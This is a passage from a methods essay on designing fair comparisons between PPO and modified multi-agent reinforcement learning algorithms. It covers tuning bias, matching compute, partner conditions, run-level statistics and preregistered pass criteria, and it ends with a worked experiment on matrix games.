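Choosing the setting with the best results can bias the comparison. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and the experimenter trains four runs with each. By chance, the best of the ten averages will on average be about 0.77 standard deviations of a single run above the true mean. If only the modified algorithm gets this search, its measured performance is inflated by that amount. Forkel and colleagues avoided the bias by training four new runs at the chosen weight of 0.05. Searching equally for both algorithms, then training new runs of each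 at its chosen setting, removes the bias.

The results of the whole search are worth publishing, because the best result alone doesn't show how much a gain depends on the exact setting. If a method beats PPO at one value of τ but loses at the values on either side, users would have to find that value again for every new task.

### Count all the training

Some modified algorithms use more data or computation than the PPO run they are compared with. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* compares IPPO with a method that rotates partners, drawing each agent's policy at random from three that learn by different algorithms. The rotating method trained for 9 million steps, so that each policy would get 3 million, while IPPO trained for 3 million. With a partner that neither had met, the rotating method averaged 175 and IPPO 129. Without an IPPO run of 9 million steps, the gap can't be attributed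 to the variety of partners.

Algorithms trained for the same number of steps can still differ greatly in training time. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reports training times for eleven algorithms given the same number of steps. On three simulated warehouse tasks, MAPPO took 12 hours on average. EMC, a method that rewards curiosity, took just over 19 days, about 38 times as long, and made fewer deliveries on all three tasks.

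Adding an adversary also changes how much data each agent gets per episode. In a two-player game, one IPPO episode provides data for both agents, but an SRPO episode provides data for one agent and its adversary. If both methods play the same total number of episodes, each SRPO agent learns from half as many as each IPPO agent. SRPO has to play twice as many episodes in total to give each agent the same number.

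The comparison needs two PPO baselines, one with the same number of episodes as the modified algorithm and one with the same total computation. The second can use the extra computation for longer training or larger batches. Larger batches are particularly useful in a test of oscillation because they reduce sampling noise. Without them, the modified algorithm might look steadier than PPO only because it collected more data.

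### Treat each kind of partner as a separate condition

A learner can be steady with one kind of partner and unstable with another, so an average over partners has no clear meaning.

| Partner | What happens in training or testing | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The partner's policy stays fixed while the agent learns | Does the agent settle when nothing else changes? |
| Noisy | The partner acts at random around a fixed average | Does the agent mistake noise for a change of policy? |
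| Co-adapting | Both agents learn in the same run | Do the agents unsettle each other? |
| Held-out | The trained agent meets a partner it never trained with | Does the policy work with strangers? |

Ganguly and colleagues used a noisy partner, although their claims concern co-adapting partners. Qu and colleagues trained co-adapting agents and tested them with held-out ones, so neither experiment can replace the other.

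Both algorithms should face the same held-out partners. In ordinary cross-play, PPO agents meet other PPO agents and modified agents meet other modified agents, so the partners change along with the algorithm. In the effort game with an entropy weight of 0.2, PPO pairs end up with one player who works 88% of the time and one who works 20%, while strategically risk-averse players with τ = 10 both work 79% of the time. Against a partner who works 20% of the time, the risk-averse player earns 0.52 on average and a randomly chosen PPO player earns 0.42. Against one who works 88% of the time, the risk-averse player earns 0.66 and the PPO player 0.73. Because the ranking depends on the partner, a fair set of partners would include both kinds.

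The comparison should also include training pairs that mix the algorithms. Atif and colleagues ran all four combinations of their two methods on predators and prey. In a cooperation game, pairing one modified agent with one PPO agent shows whose behavior changed the outcome. If the mixed pair is as steady as two modified agents, one modified agent is enough to steady its partner.

### Choose games in which caution has opposite effects

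As shown earlier, return-level risk aversion raises the indifference point in both the stag hunt and the effort game, which hurts cooperation in the first and helps it in the second. A modification that only shrinks PPO's steps moves neither point, so running both games can separate the effects of risk aversion from those of slower learning. The risk aversion has to be scaled to each game's payoffs.

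Published tests tend to use only games that suit the method. Ganguly and colleagues trained only in a stag hunt, while Qu and colleagues' theory of free-riding and their cooking game both involve effort that lowers an agent's own reward.

Neither of these games makes exact learners cycle, so the experiment also needs one that does. The earlier trainee example can fill this role. The trainee gains 1 for working alongside a helper, loses 0.6 for working and gets 0 for shirking. The helper has the same payoffs as in the effort game. If plain PPO with zero entropy bonus shows no swings in this game when reversals are counted, there is probably an error in the count or the training run.

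A comparison also needs evidence that the agents learned something. Atif and colleagues replayed their trained agents against random opponents, and on the smaller grid trained predators caught random prey 1.8 to 2.9 times as fast as random predators did. They point out that a widely used evaluation protocol for cooperative agents, proposed by Gorsane and colleagues in 2022, includes no such test and compares methods only with each other. In a matrix game, the equivalent test pairs PPO with a frozen partner whose behavior makes one action clearly better. If PPO did not learn to choose that action, its training would have been too short or its settings poor.

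### Record returns, total payoffs and policies

Each agent's return and the pair's total payoff show whether caution helped the individual agents and the pair as a whole. Both measures have to use the game's original payoffs, since the modified algorithm trains on an objective that includes a penalty.

Neither score can replace a record of the policies, because very different policies can earn the same reward.

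In *Two-Bridge*, Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a StarCraft II task that agents can win either by reaching a beacon or by defeating the enemy. The win rate combines the two outcomes. Counting them separately showed that the agents rarely won a fight, even with five units against three, and usually failed by running out of time. But the counts pool 96 episodes from three training runs, so they don't show whether the runs differed. If 32 episodes ended at the beacon, for example, one run might always have gone there and the other two never, or each run might have gone there a third of the time.

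The timing of a measurement matters as much as what it includes. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested each policy every 50,000 training steps and used the best score from the last 50 tests. This hides oscillation almost completely. A pair of hunters that keeps swinging between joint Stag and joint Hare would score 5 each, the same as a pair that always hunts the stag.

Reporting the best test result also favors noisy policies. Suppose a hunter always chooses Stag with a partner who does so 70% of the time. The hunter's true average is 2, but the average over 100 test episodes has a standard error of about 0.46. The best of 50 such tests will have an expected score of about 3. A hunter who always chooses Hare also has a true average of 2, but would be reported at exactly 2.

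Li and colleagues tested their agents at 122 evenly spaced checkpoints over 20 million training steps, with 32 episodes at each checkpoint, and plotted the whole curve. Such a curve can show a policy getting worse. Averaging over runs can still hide swings, and 32 episodes are too few to estimate a cooperation rate precisely, so the action probabilities are worth saving as well.

### Count training groups, not episodes

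Each independently trained group of agents counts as one observation, because agents in the same group affect each other's learning. Successive checkpoints don't add observations, since they come from the same training run, and extra test episodes only measure the same policies more precisely.

*IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* shows how a comparison can lose track of its unit. With the unfamiliar partner, the rewards were 175 ± 180 for the rotating method and 129 ± 154 for IPPO. The researchers concluded from the overlapping standard deviations that the difference was not statistically significant. But a standard deviation measures how much single episodes vary, and the uncertainty of an average shrinks as episodes are added. With about 110 episodes per method, the same gap would equal two standard errors. Even then, the comparison would cover only the particular teams that were trained,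 and the researchers don't state how many runs they trained. The data show neither that the methods differ nor that they are equivalent.

The same mistake is easy to make with cross-play tables. With 30 training runs, there are 870 ways to seat agents from two different runs together, but each run appears in 58 of them, so one unusual run affects many cells. Forkel and colleagues propose splitting the runs into separate pairs, which gives 15 independent results. For their main Hanabi scores, they used the ordinary method, which includes every cell, because a single run took more than 40 hours. They had four runs, which give 12 cells but only two separate pairs. At an entropy weight of 0.01, the reported standard error of the two-player cross-play score is 1.89, but it would be about 4.6 if the 12 cells carried no more information than two pairs. The improvement from 15.45 to 24.45 is still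 convincing, because similar jumps occurred with three, four and five players. The lead of 0.15 over the best earlier method is less certain.

### Compare runs that split between two outcomes

In cooperation games, runs often end at one of two equilibria. Suppose nine of ten runs of a modified algorithm end in joint Stag, against six of ten for PPO. If the algorithm made no difference, every arrangement of the 15 joint Stag outcomes among the 20 runs would be equally likely. The modified algorithm has at least nine of them in 2,352 of the 15,504 arrangements, or 15%. Counting equally large gaps in PPO's favor doubles this, so the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is 0.30.

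| Runs per algorithm | Cooperative runs, modified | Cooperative runs, PPO | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 18 | 12 | 0.065 |
| 30 | 27 | 18 | 0.015 |

If the true rates are 90% and 60%, an experiment needs about 38 runs per algorithm to have an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. That many runs take far more compute in Hanabi than in a matrix game.

Means and standard deviations describe such results badly. If six runs end with a payoff of 5 and four with a payoff of 2, the mean is 3.8 and the standard deviation is about 1.5. No run had a payoff near 3.8, and the usual shaded band of one standard deviation around the mean would reach 5.3, above the highest possible payoff.

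Split results are probably common in published tables. Papadopoulos and colleagues report 300 ± 300 for QMIX in one Overcooked kitchen, which matches one run at 600 and another at 0. Another entry, 86.67 ± 122.57, matches one run at 260 and two at 0. These individual scores are inferred, and they imply two or three runs, although the benchmark's stated method uses five. Either way, probably no run scored near the reported average.

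Li and colleagues use a set of statistics that Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2021 for experiments with few runs. The interquartile mean is the average of the scores that remain after dropping the lowest and highest quarters, which limits the effect of a few extreme runs. A bootstrap interval shows the uncertainty in a statistic. To compute it, the experimenter thousands of times draws a new set of runs at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the statistic. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. When the experiment covers several tasks, the experimenter redraws the runs separately within each task. The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of one algorithm beats a random run of the other, with ties counted as half.

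In the example with ten runs each, the probability of improvement is 0.65, with a bootstrap interval of about 0.45 to 0.80. The interval includes 0.5, so we can't conclude from these runs that the modified algorithm is better. The interquartile mean is less suitable when runs split between two outcomes. If 15 of 20 runs end in joint Stag and five in joint Hare, it discards the five failures and equals 5, the same as if every run had succeeded. The number of cooperative runs and a plot with one point per run are then more informative.

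### Fix the predictions before the final runs

Atif and colleagues recorded twelve time-stamped predictions before measuring coordination in trained agents. They used ten seeds per condition, and each seed fixed the layout of obstacles, so they could compare the methods seed by seed. A difference counted only if it went in the same direction in at least eight of ten seeds, was statistically significant at the 5% level and reached a minimum size. A script labeled each prediction as supported, refuted or not supported. They report eleven verdicts and omit the one for a prediction about an earlier training budget.

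Several conditions are necessary because each one alone is weak evidence. If two methods were equally good, one of them would still win on eight or more of ten seeds 11% of the time. With ten paired seeds, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test can give a two-sided p-value as low as 0.002. With five, the lowest possible value is 0.0625, so the comparison cannot reach the 5% level even if the new method wins on every seed.

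Experimenters also have to fix the number of tests in advance. Four kinds of partner and five outcomes give 20 comparisons. If these were independent and the algorithms did not differ, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 64%. Atif and colleagues corrected for this with Holm's method, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Naming one or two main outcomes beforehand also helps.

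### A complete experiment

Suppose we want to test the claim that strategic risk aversion stops PPO agents from oscillating when both are learning, without lowering their rewards. We can use three matrix games: the trainee game, the stag hunt and the effort game. The players have separate networks. The predictions below assume small, exact steps and an adversary that always plays the exact worst case. Risk aversion τ is 2 in the trainee and effort games and 0.2 in the stag hunt, where both hunters initially choose Stag 85% of the time.

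| Game | PPO, no entropy bonus | PPO, entropy weight 0.2 | Strategic risk aversion, no entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee game | Circles around 60% work for both; total 0.60 on average | Trainee works 51%, helper 61%; total 0.57 | Trainee works 67%, helper 85%; total 0.78 |
| Stag hunt | Joint Stag; total 10 | Joint Stag; total 10 | Joint Hare; total 4 |
| Effort game | One works, one shirks; total 1.6 | One works 88%, the other 20%; total 1.38 | One works, one shirks; total 1.6 |

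In the trainee game, the entropy bonus and strategic risk aversion both stop the policies from circling, so comparing risk aversion with PPO at an entropy weight of zero would prove little. The policies settle at different points under the two methods, and the pair of agents earns more with risk aversion.

The experiment compares IPPO, SRPO, and a version of SRPO's code in which the partner's current policy replaces the adversary. This third algorithm keeps SRPO's way of collecting data but removes the caution. It must first match IPPO's results when both get the same data.

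The experimenter then tests 50 settings of each algorithm, with five runs per setting. All three algorithms use the same ranges for the learning rate, clipping limit, number of epochs, batch size and entropy weight, which varies from 0 to 0.5. SRPO's settings also vary τ. The experimenter picks each algorithm's best setting by the same rule, written down in advance, such as the highest total payoff among settings with few reversals, and publishes the results for all 50 settings. A second IPPO baseline uses twice as many episodes per batch.

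The final test uses 40 new training pairs per algorithm in each game. With steps of 0.05 times the slope, exact learners in the trainee game complete a circle in about 126 updates, so a run of 2,000 updates would cover about 16. PPO's speed will differ, so a short pilot run can set the length of the runs. Every run saves both players' action probabilities after each update. The two main outcomes are the number of reversals larger than 0.05 in the second half of training and the pair's average total payoff over the same period.

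Some further runs pair an SRPO agent with an IPPO agent, and others freeze one partner halfway through. At the end, all trained agents play the same held-out partners, drawn in equal numbers from IPPO runs, SRPO runs and a few fixed policies. These conditions help explain a difference but aren't part of the pass criterion for the claim.

The claim passes the test if SRPO reverses less often than the IPPO baselines and than the program without the adversary, and if its total payoff is at most 5% below theirs in each of the three games. The test should use the bootstrap interval for each difference. If an interval includes both zero and an effect large enough to matter, the result is inconclusive and the experiment needs more runs.

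Two results would refute the claim. The first is that, in the trainee game, tuned IPPO or the program without the adversary reverses as rarely as SRPO and earns as much, with intervals narrow enough to rule out a worthwhile difference. Tuning or the changed data collection would then explain the steadiness. The second is that SRPO's total payoff in the stag hunt falls by more than 5%. The calculation predicts a fall from 10 to 4 at these settings. Hunters who go straight to joint Hare and stay there never reverse, so counting only reversals would make this failure look like a success.
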